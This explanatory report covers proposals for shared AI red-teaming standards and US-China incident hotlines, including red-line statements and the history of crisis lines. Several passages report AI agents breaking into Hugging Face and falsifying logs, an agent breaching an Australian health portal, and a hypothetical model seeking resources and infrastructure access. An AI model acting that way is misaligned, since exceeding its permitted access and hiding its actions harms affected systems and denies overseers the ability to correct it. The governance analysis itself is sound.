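# Minimum international commitments on AI: shared red-teaming standards and government hotlines for AI incidents

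## Why governments are discussing AI hotlines and common tests

A minimum international commitment on artificial intelligence (AI) is an obligation that all states developing or hosting advanced AI should accept, whatever else they disagree about. Advocates also call such obligations "baseline" or "non-negotiable". Proposals often include a shared method for testing advanced models for dangerous behaviour and a direct line for governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

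By late 2026 the United States and China were discussing both ideas. In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard. He warned against illusions about how far the two countries differ.

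### The basic terms

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses a narrower definition. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that is only potentially harmful is an "AI hazard". If the hospital's engineers cut the connection seconds before its systems fail, the event is a hazard under the OECD's definitions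 but an incident under the broader one. A warning system needs the broader definition, because a government wants to hear about a stray AI system before it does damage as well as after. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* also leaves each jurisdiction free to decide which incidents and hazards to address, so two governments can use the same terms and still report different events.

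Most AI incidents do not concern foreign ministries. A critical AI incident is one serious enough, and of enough concern to another state, to justify an urgent alert between governments. The scale of the harm does not by itself determine whether an incident is critical. A brief and harmless intrusion into a rival's missile-warning network would call for a message within minutes, while an "AI disaster", the OECD's most serious category, could stay within one country's borders. techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms* describes that category as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

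Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an adversary or a careless user might. For example, testers pose as criminals and keep rewording a request to get a model to help them plan an attack on a power grid. A red-teaming standard is an agreement on what testers look for, how much access and effort they have, how they score the results and what they report. The standards under discussion cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time.

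A hotline is a direct communication link that governments keep ready for crises. The best-known example is the one the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed them that ordinary diplomatic messages travelled too slowly (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). In 2026 officials and journalists mostly called the planned US-China link an incident channel.

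Shared red-teaming standards and incident hotlines count as minimum commitments because every state could accept them. *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, a 2026 article in the American law and policy journal Just Security, describes another such commitment, a "floor-level" duty to respond when another country's regulator identifies a harmful AI system. The duty is set low enough that each signatory can meet it under its existing laws.

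### An accident that looks like an attack

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, such as browsing websites and running code, with little human supervision. Suppose a company is testing an agent that leaves its assigned systems and breaks into a network in another country. The defenders there trace the intrusion to a foreign address, but a foreign intelligence service could have left the same traces.

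This happened in 2026, though not between rivals. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents running on models from the US company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs during a safety exercise. It also reported that Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The Australian case turned an engineering failure at a private company into a matter between two governments.

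Australia is an ally of the United States and had little reason to suspect an American attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* what would happen if agents instead got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He saw no clear way for either government to assure the other that no deliberate attack was underway. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that incidents could be accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, or deliberate attacks using AI. A government under pressure could mistake an accident for an attack and respond as if it were one.

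Speed makes this worse. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes the outcome both governments want to avoid, in which an automated weapon or cyber system reacts to a provocation before any human has considered it, a system on the other side reacts in turn, and the exchange escalates too fast for the people in charge to control. This scenario is a projection, unlike the break-ins, which are documented. But a hotline costs little and could also help in a slower crisis, when humans do make the decisions but have only a few hours and bad information.

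In 2024, before any of these events, Ruhl, who manages a fund on global catastrophic risks, described two further uses for a hotline. In one, an American autonomous military system in the South China Sea malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, and the US military wants to tell the Chinese military that the system's behaviour is unintended. In the other, China learns that a civilian model from a third country has begun to accumulate resources on stock markets and seek access to systems linked with critical infrastructure. Beijing would then call Washington to organise a joint response, without either side accusing the other.

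A government can also misread a situation when no AI system has escaped control. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, relays a CNN report that in spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. According to that false report, the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military hurriedly prepared to intercept it by force. Biddle complains that alarm over rogue AI has drawn attention away from errors like this, which happen under direct human supervision. The case also shows a limit of hotlines. A duty to report escaped agents would not have covered it, and the Americans could not have reported an AI incident while they still believed the AI's output. A habit of asking the other side before acting might have helped.

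### A release that nobody tested for its dangers

The second danger arises earlier, when a developer puts a model into use without knowing, or without anyone else knowing, what harm it can do. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, in its account of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, points out that an incident in one country can come from a model that a company built in a second and runs on computers in a third. People in the first country therefore depend on the tests that the developer in the second chose to run.

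In December 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to generate thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people who had not consented, some of them minors. Just Security reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X, Musk's social network. Each acted on its own timetable and under its own law, and xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal. The article argues that the harm was predictable and that hardly any government disputed that it was a harm. A common test could have revealed the problem before users did, but only if its designers had thought to check for such images.

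The case for testing is stronger for rarer and more serious harms, since nobody wants to learn of them from users. According to Just Security, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, produced by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, found that current AI systems can help non-experts design dangerous biological agents. Someone with that help could cause harm in any country.

It is hard for outsiders to know how much safety testing AI developers do. A September 2026 column reprinted by Jewish World Review cites figures from the organisation Concordia showing that only five of China's ten leading developers of general-purpose models published safety evaluation results alongside any release over the past year. Some of the other five may have run tests without publishing the results, but foreign governments would have little way of knowing. Even when developers publish results, officials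 can learn little about how models compare if each company chooses its own tests.

### Who knows and who can act

Private developers hold most of the relevant information. They see the logs of their own agents and use their most capable models internally before releasing them to the public. The Future Society found that dangerous behaviour often appears first during this internal use, which external documentation rules did not cover. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, took place during an exercise, not through a product on sale. But businesses that build a model into their services see effects that its developer does not, and confidentiality clauses often prevent the two from sharing information. The public and the authorities learn of incidents mainly from journalists, social media and lawsuits.

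Governments have the powers needed to respond when an AI incident crosses a border. They can warn hospitals and electricity companies, order a company to shut down a system, and hold back their own armed forces. The US government can also assure Beijing, with authority, that the US military had no part in an intrusion, which OpenAI cannot do even if it calls the victim to apologise.

AI safety or security institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that evaluate advanced models. They have technical staff but no enforcement powers, and The Future Society warns that gaining such powers would damage the cooperation that gives them early access to companies' models. Regulators with enforcement powers often lack the expertise to use them. This lack of expertise is greater in the US-China case. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* says both governments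 were in the early stages of forming positions on AI risks and recruiting experts, and urges them to bring in outside specialists.

### Why neither commitment limits how capable AI may become

A duty to send an alert begins only when something has gone wrong, and it doesn't stop the company concerned from training a more powerful model the next day. A testing standard sets out how testers search for dangerous behaviour but doesn't limit what a model may be able to do. A government could add such a limit, for instance by forbidding the release of any model that fails the tests, but that would be a separate and much more contentious commitment.

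Diplomats class the hotline as a confidence-building measure. Such measures, which also include notification, observation and regular contact, make rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting their weapons or technology. Ruhl recommends them for AI because they avoid the dispute over American export controls on advanced chips. Even his more ambitious suggestion, that each country notify the other of major training runs, would reveal something about a rival's progress without slowing it.

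Hotlines and common tests are negotiable because they are modest commitments. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Standard reported. Chan told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. On the Chinese side, Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition, and points to the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems.

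In May 2026 the R Street Institute accepted in *AI Dialogue with China* that crisis channels and discussions of shared risk would not constrain American developers, but warned against a drift toward enforceable limits, which other nations could use to catch up. The Washington Naval Treaty, which capped the battleship fleets of the 1920s, and the Biological Weapons Convention had both started as talks, it noted. Tom's Hardware raised the possibility that an alert system might grow into joint pacing of AI development, and reported China's concern that a slowdown could be used to hamper Chinese AI. Because these concerns are about later steps, both sides have reason to keep the first steps narrow. But a state could then fully honour its commitments on red-teaming and hotlines while its companies built something very dangerous.

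### The parts that have to work

A hotline is the most visible part of a five-part process: detecting an incident, reporting it to government, checking it against a threshold, alerting other governments and responding. Chan's hospital example shows how these parts connect if we assume that the AI system responsible belongs to a company abroad.

First, the company or the hospital has to notice the intrusion and work out that an AI system caused it, which false logs can delay. The company must then quickly report it to its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could tell each other anything. Next, officials compare the event with a notification threshold, a written test for whether they must inform the other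 government. Without one, they have to improvise during a crisis and have every incentive to wait.

The alert has to reach a person who understands it and has the authority to act. Triolo expects this to take dedicated technical staff, while Sisson would send any incident touching nuclear command systems rapidly to the two leaders. In the final step, the response, the first government stops the system and passes on the technical details that the hospital needs, and the second holds off retaliation while it checks the first government's account. The Future Society found that plans for this often exist only on paper, whereas aviation and nuclear operators must rehearse theirs. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren would also have governments use calmer times to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely and review each incident afterwards.

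A testing standard has four parts: method, execution, reporting and checking. The method sets out which dangers testers look for and how much effort they put into elicitation, which is the use of prompting, tools and extra training to bring out what a model can do. That effort matters because a team that spends an afternoon on a model may call it harmless when a team with a month and better tools would not. Execution means that competent testers apply the method to the model people will use, not an earlier or tamer version. The testers could come from the developer, a government institute or an outside firm.

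Reporting rules determine who sees the results. Foreign governments need enough detail to judge the risk, but a full account of how testers made a model misbehave would also help anyone who wants to do the same. Checking, or verification, lets one party confirm that another is keeping a commitment. A second team might repeat some of the tests or inspect the first team's records. Government institutes can already do some of this when a developer gives them access. However, Just Security reports that there is not yet a credible way to verify claims about a model's capabilities, training or safeguards.

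## Proposals for a short list of global commitments

Calls for hotlines and common tests are older than the break-ins of 2026. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California, held a workshop on how AI models might start or worsen a crisis between states. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) reports the results. Participants from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society proposed crisis hotlines, incident sharing and joint red teaming, along with table-top exercises, shared test data, published reports on each model's abilities and limits, and labels showing where content came from.

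A government could use the hotline to ask who or what caused a dangerous event, and in calmer times to explain which actions it would not tolerate. For red teaming, the participants had in mind exercises like Locked Shields, a NATO cyber defence event that drew more than two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022. These exercises teach people about the risks, but they don't oblige anyone to test a model before release. Shoker and colleagues came closer to a standard by suggesting that states share their baseline tests. They noted that some researchers even expected rivals to develop the tests together, since every state wants its own systems to be safe.

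All the measures were voluntary, and companies could adopt them without waiting for governments. The participants also noted that officials cannot reassure a rival about an AI system if they don't know what companies in their own country have built, a problem that has since become more pressing.

### From red lines to reporting

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of leading scientists from China and Western countries. In Beijing in March 2024 the scientists started with prohibitions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

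- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

To enforce these red lines, governments would register the largest models and training runs, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists asked for more investment in red teaming but did not propose a hotline.

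Six months later, in Venice, the emphasis moved to preparation. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for an international body to ensure that states adopt "a minimal set" of measures, including model registration and tripwires (pre-agreed signs that a model needs closer control). National safety authorities would also set up incident reporting and write a global contingency plan for severe incidents.

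The Venice statement goes into more detail on testing. Developers would test regularly for dangerous capabilities, and independent auditors with access to staff, systems and records would check their claims before release. Developers of the most capable models would also have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe. Countries could write their own rules as long as they were similar enough for each to recognise the others' results. The statement contains much of a testing standard and a duty to report incidents, but no hotline between governments.

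In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations, according to a press release from the Global Call (2025). Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

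CoinGeek reported that the campaign gave examples of possible red lines but did not endorse any of them. The examples included a ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons and a ban on releasing uncontrolled cyber agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. This made the text easy to sign, but it left governments to choose the red lines, which is the most difficult part of the work.

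Governments are about to miss the deadline. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Even if every government did as he asked, agreement would come almost a year late.

### Two proposals from 2026

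In response to the Grok scandal, Just Security made a more practical proposal. It would link the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada in a permanent network that also included China. Members would be bound to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever an AI harm crossed a border. The major economies would also sign notification agreements containing the minimum duty to respond. Just Security calls these agreements the equivalent of nuclear hotlines and expects them to take only months, because they need no new treaty body. For testing, it suggests that countries recognise each other's safety assessments, using the OECD's AI principles as a common basis.

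The comparison with nuclear hotlines is loose. A military command that has found an intruder in its network cannot wait a day for data from abroad, as a regulator dealing with illegal images can. The 1963 line between Washington and Moscow also did not oblige anyone to act on its messages, whereas the proposed agreements would legally bind governments to respond. Negotiating that duty may well take longer than setting up a line. The network would suit a slow harm that spreads through many countries, as the Grok images did, but governments would need a faster channel for anything that looks like an attack.

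National leaders proposed their own list in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories, including the German chancellor, the president of the European Commission and the prime ministers of Canada, Australia and Singapore. They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

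The leaders' call for global oversight is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Its two organisers, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway, also chose not to ask for a slowdown, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). OpenAI had asked for more in June, when it called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown if necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A company commits itself to little by making such a request while no such organisation exists, whereas governments that sign a text may have to carry it out.

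Stubb told reporters that he wanted the United States and China to join, and he left the form of the new institution open so that distrust of the UN would not deter governments. But Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that neither country had signed, nor had Britain, France, Japan or India. Without the two leading AI powers, the call cannot yet serve as a minimum that everyone accepts.

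The proposals differ most over incidents. Several would have governments share reports, but few include a line for urgent calls.

| Proposal | Date | What states would do | Common testing | Hotline or incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Berkeley workshop, Shoker and colleagues | 2023 | Choose from a list of voluntary measures | Joint exercises and shared baseline tests | Hotline and incident sharing |
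| Beijing statement, IDAIS | March 2024 | Enforce five red lines and register large models | More red teaming; international audit of national rules | Neither |
| Venice statement, IDAIS | September 2024 | Adopt minimal preparedness measures and require safety cases | Regular tests and independent audits, with mutual recognition | Incident reports |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | September 2025 | Agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Not specified | Neither |
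| Rapid response network, Just Security | 2026 | Exchange data within 24 to 48 hours and respond to reported harms | Mutual recognition of safety assessments | Incident reports and notification agreements likened to hotlines |
| Leaders' call, President of the Republic of Finland | September 2026 | Coordinate standards and explore a new institution | Mandatory tests before deployment and common standards | Incident reports |

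The workshop and Just Security proposals come closest to combining the two commitments, but neither specifies which dangers testers should look for or how hard they should try to find them.

### Banning an outcome or requiring a step

The red lines forbid certain conduct, such as building an AI system that can copy itself without permission. Commitments on testing and notification set procedures, requiring a developer to examine such a system or a government to warn others if it escapes.

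The conduct of AI systems is harder to regulate, partly because nobody can yet prove that a model will behave acceptably. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article published on an OECD website in support of the Global Call, distinguishes bans on how people use AI from bans on how AI systems behave.

Governments could ban certain uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, even where a system is capable of them. A ban on model behaviour would be stricter, because developers would have to build a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon even when a user tries to trick it.

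*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that developers of many current language models probably cannot show that their models meet this requirement. Engineers often cannot trace why a model produces a given output, and users keep finding prompts that get around its safeguards. A treaty that banned the behaviour and demanded proof could therefore keep many of today's chatbots off the market. The article accepts this consequence and compares AI developers to nuclear operators, who must prove that a plant is safe before they run it. Governments that want their AI industries to grow are unlikely to accept this. A duty to test is much easier to meet, because a developer complies by running the tests and reporting the results, even if they are bad.

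Red lines are also hard to define. One of the Beijing red lines forbids AI systems to seek power, but an agent that rents extra computers to finish a user's task has also gained resources, and it is unclear whether the ban should cover it. A notification rule needs definitions too, but mistakes in them do less harm. An overly broad rule would send officials some unnecessary messages, while an equally broad ban would outlaw useful products.

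Governments also dislike limits on their own power. Shoker and colleagues observed that states rarely accept much transparency about their capabilities, and are even less willing to restrict them without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. They hoped to avoid this problem by separating safety from performance, so that rivals could share research on safety but not on performance. The separation is incomplete because, by their own account, red teaming an AI model often means discovering what it can do, and a rival would want that information.

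The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly governments move on bans. On 21 November 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had wanted to open negotiations on a rule book. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. A ban on some civilian uses of AI might meet less resistance, since a weapons ban would directly take away a military advantage. But several of the red lines campaigners propose concern autonomous weapons.

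Some bans are still possible. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had announced any plan to let AI make that decision, so the agreement required little change from either.

The two kinds of commitment depend on each other. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a discussion among 76 experts in London in December 2025, many of whom feared that red lines would remain symbolic without technical verification. The experts broadly preferred gradual steps to waiting for an ambitious treaty. Governments could, for example, write safeguards into their purchasing rules or adapt a model law to their own legal systems. The Future Society, which helped to launch the Global Call, also argues that incident reports can show where new red lines are needed.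 Red lines can also give testers a list of dangers to look for.

### Many members or demanding terms

Researchers who study treaties distinguish breadth, the number of states that take part, from depth, how much an agreement changes what those states do. Broader agreements are often shallower. Suppose three states currently require no testing before a company releases a model. The first would accept a requirement of up to 30 days of testing, the second up to 20 and the third only two. A rule that all three accept cannot exceed two days, but the first two could agree on 20 if the third stays out.

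Advocates of a short list would often prefer a rule requiring two days of testing in every country to one requiring 20 days that a reluctant state rejects. If that state is home to the most dangerous model, 20 days of testing elsewhere will not protect anyone from it. Its companies could also release their models sooner than foreign competitors, who would then press their own governments to relax the rule. A low standard that covers every developer at least prevents countries from competing by having no standard at all.

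The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom suggested in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply so well with treaties because they mostly sign ones that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that penalties matter less than people think.

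They therefore measured depth against what states would have done without the treaty. If all three states in the example already required two days of testing, they would comply with a two-day rule and nothing would change. A 20-day rule would change a great deal, but it would also tempt each state to let its own companies release early while the others waited. Deeper agreements increase this temptation and so need stronger penalties.

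This is a serious warning for a testing standard, because governments could write down what the most careful companies already do, announce full compliance and make those companies' models no safer. The standard would have some effect on less careful developers. Half of China's leading developers had published no safety evaluations with their recent models, so even a simple duty to publish would change some developers' behaviour there. The number of developers that change their behaviour is therefore a better measure of the standard's effect than the compliance rate, which also counts developers that already met the standard.

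The warning applies less to a hotline. Downs and his colleagues were concerned with agreements that a member can gain by breaking while others keep them. When an accident looks like an attack, both governments usually want the truth to be known, so a promise that is easy to keep can still prevent a disaster. A government may be tempted to hide an embarrassing accident, but staying silent risks retaliation.

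A hotline can also start with very few members. Shoker and colleagues count this among the advantages of confidence-building measures, because bargaining takes less time and money with fewer parties. Two rivals can benefit from a hotline even if no one else joins, whereas a testing standard loses much of its value when a major developer stays out.

### Does a minimum stay a minimum?

Critics worry that a minimum will become the most that governments and companies do. After signing, ministers can present the agreement as proof that they have dealt with the danger, and companies can oppose any stricter national law as a departure from the international standard. xAI blocked Grok's images only where they were illegal, which suggests that some companies would do only what a global minimum required.

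Mutual recognition could make this worse if some countries test less rigorously than others, because a developer can take its model to the least demanding assessor and use the result everywhere. Just Security expects mutual recognition to stop companies from exploiting permissive countries, which it can do if the countries test equally well.

cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* quotes Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, who warned that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against computer intrusion, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. This could deter companies within reach of European or American courts, but it would do little about a developer in an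 uncooperative country, and a prosecution months later would not help two governments in the first hours of a crisis. Governments could enforce these laws and set up a hotline as well.

Supporters of modest agreements reply that such agreements can grow. Shoker and colleagues write that confidence-building measures can "start small" and later become formal rules, and they consider these measures especially useful where trust is low. The ozone treaties are an encouraging example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits on harmful chemicals. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required cuts, and in 1990 its members agreed to phase out the main chemicals.

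The ozone treaties had advantages that an AI agreement may lack. Manufacturers could develop substitutes for the chemicals, scientists could measure the damage, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The weapons talks had no comparable advantages and have grown very little. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained to the Los Angeles Times that governments had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year". Shoker and colleagues note that states can discard voluntary measures more easily than treaties, so such measures can also shrink.

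The R Street Institute, which opposes AI limits, also assumes that small agreements lead to larger ones when it warns of a drift towards enforceable limits. Spielkamp, by contrast, fears years of talks that produce nothing. The outcome could depend partly on how an agreement is designed. A short list with fixed review dates and a shared record of incidents would give governments regular occasions to add to it, and some evidence for doing so. In their September 2026 call, the leaders asked for shared incident reports but set no review date.

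### What international forums have done

The United Nations has the widest membership and has mostly created forums for study and discussion. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about the technology's opportunities and risks. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that the panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, the day the leaders launched their call. Guterres welcomed both the brief and the call, and invited AI companies and safety institutes to work with the panel. An agreed account of the dangers would help people write a testing standard, but the panel's task is to assess research, and it doesn't pass urgent alerts between governments.

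The UN also scheduled a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026, which the experts in London had hoped to use to advance red lines. Guterres's appeal in November suggests that much work remained afterwards.

The Associated Press reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. A briefing creates no commitments. The Council can impose obligations on all UN members, which formally makes it the most powerful forum, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and none of the five was among the first signatories of the leaders' call.

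A separate series of AI summits began in Britain in 2023. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union committed to identifying risk levels that frontier models must not pass without effective safeguards. Technology companies also signed voluntary safety commitments there. According to Just Security, Altman said at the India summit in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needed something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Stubb has since said he would personally prefer a similar institution. Participants in the 2023 workshop had called the IAEA analogy potentially problematic. The summits have also supported a network of AI institutes that runs joint tests, and an article in Just Security proposes that this network handle incident notifications.

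The G7, a group of large democratic economies, has focused on how developers behave. Its Hiroshima AI Process calls on organisations not to develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, harm individuals or help terrorists. Støre wants the G7 to do more because he considers the UN's scope broad and thinks a smaller forum can focus better. But China is not a member, so the G7 could write a testing standard without one of the two governments that most need to share it.

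In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and an action plan his government published at the same time called for AI risk testing and sharing information about threats. These aims overlap with the minimum commitments. But if the G7 and a Chinese-led organisation each wrote their own tests, companies could meet one standard without giving the other side any evidence it trusted.

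The G20 includes both the United States and China. The United States was due to host its summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, but President Trump's reluctance to add guardrails made the country unlikely to sponsor global rules. Støre wants to involve Britain, which takes over the presidency next. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency, although Britain had not signed the leaders' call.

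## How existing crisis lines work and how they have performed

Governments have run crisis lines since 1963. Some connect national leaders, some armed forces, and some technical offices staffed around the clock. An AI line could copy any of these designs, but they handle messages very differently, and some have worked much better than others.

### A written line between leaders

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word settlement offer from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Before the White House had finished its reply, Moscow sent a second, tougher message, according to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history of the line on the blog Electrospaces. Both leaders ended up using the news media to communicate because it was faster.

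Eight months later the two governments agreed on a direct line. In a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each promised to keep its end working and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. The line was for emergencies, but they did not define the word. American diplomats had argued that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list every situation that might call for its use.

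A technical annex set out the equipment. Messages travelled by telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. A Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer each later cut the cable by accident. Each government gave the other four sets of teleprinters in its own alphabet, so that Washington could write in English and Moscow in Russian. The receiving side translated the messages, to preserve the nuances of the original.

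The two governments also had to encrypt messages without showing each other how they protected their own secrets. They chose a commercial Norwegian machine that cost about $1,000. It combined each message with a random tape of the same length, which the operators destroyed after use. This method is unbreakable if the operators follow the rules. Each country made the tapes for its outgoing messages, and its embassy delivered the matching copies to the other government.

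The Washington-Moscow hotline has always carried written messages, not the phone calls shown in films. Writing gives leaders time to think, whereas a caller expects an immediate answer, and a hasty or misheard one could make a crisis worse. Presidents now also speak by phone over a separate link, but they usually schedule those calls in advance so that interpreters can attend.

Engineers have replaced the equipment on the Washington–Moscow hotline several times. Satellite circuits came into service in 1978, and fax machines, which could send maps and charts, were added in 1986, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1984). Since 2008 the two governments have sent messages by email, while the operators coordinate by chat.

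At the Pentagon, six teams of two work eight-hour shifts, each led by an officer who also translates. If a message is urgent, the officer translates it aloud to the president over a secure line. For less urgent messages, the officer sends the White House a rough written translation, and State Department translators help produce a final version later. Under a 1985 directive, two people must take part in sending any message, and only the president can approve it.

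Washington sends a test message every even hour and Moscow every odd hour. The operators avoid politics and choose poems, short stories or passages about nature, music or art. If the line fails in either direction, someone should notice within about two hours.

### A permanently staffed centre

In the autumn of 1983, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to disaster more than once. A Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American missiles, and Moscow misread a NATO exercise, Able Archer, as possible preparation for a nuclear strike. Two US senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, were already promoting joint centres to watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident.

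*Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how negotiators narrowed the original plan for the centres. The senators' working group had wanted them to host discussions of nuclear doctrine and help manage crises. The Soviet delegation insisted on a strictly nuclear role, and the agreement of September 1987 gave the centres the modest job of exchanging information required by other agreements. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence.

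If a treaty requires Russia to report that it has moved a missile launcher, an officer in Moscow enters the details in an agreed format and sends them to Washington. A watch officer there translates the message immediately and forwards it to the relevant agencies. No minister has to approve it, because both governments have authorised such messages in advance. The centres can also send free-text messages about matters that no treaty covers.

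Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff the American centre all year round, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). They work in six languages, according to the department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, and exchange notifications with dozens of governments besides Russia's. Every two hours they test the Russian line's equipment and staff by contacting a person at the other end.

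The centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. Under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited long-range nuclear weapons, the two countries exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. In 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States sent 1,182 notifications under the treaty and received 891, roughly as many as in earlier years. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, but both sides kept testing the line and promised to keep using it to announce missile launches.

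New START expired in February 2026, which removed a large part of this traffic, but the centre still has other work. Its work covered missile launches, chemical weapons destruction and international cyber incidents when Gamberini (2024) described a visit there in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*. TIME reported that many experts considered a similar line to Beijing realistic, and that the centre was experimenting with machine translation in case it needed more languages than it could staff.

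### Telephone lines between militaries

The United States and China have relied mostly on telephones. They announced a secure line between their presidents in 1998 and agreed on another between their defence departments in 2008, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). They added video to the defence line in 2015 and chose it as a way to notify each other of major military activities.

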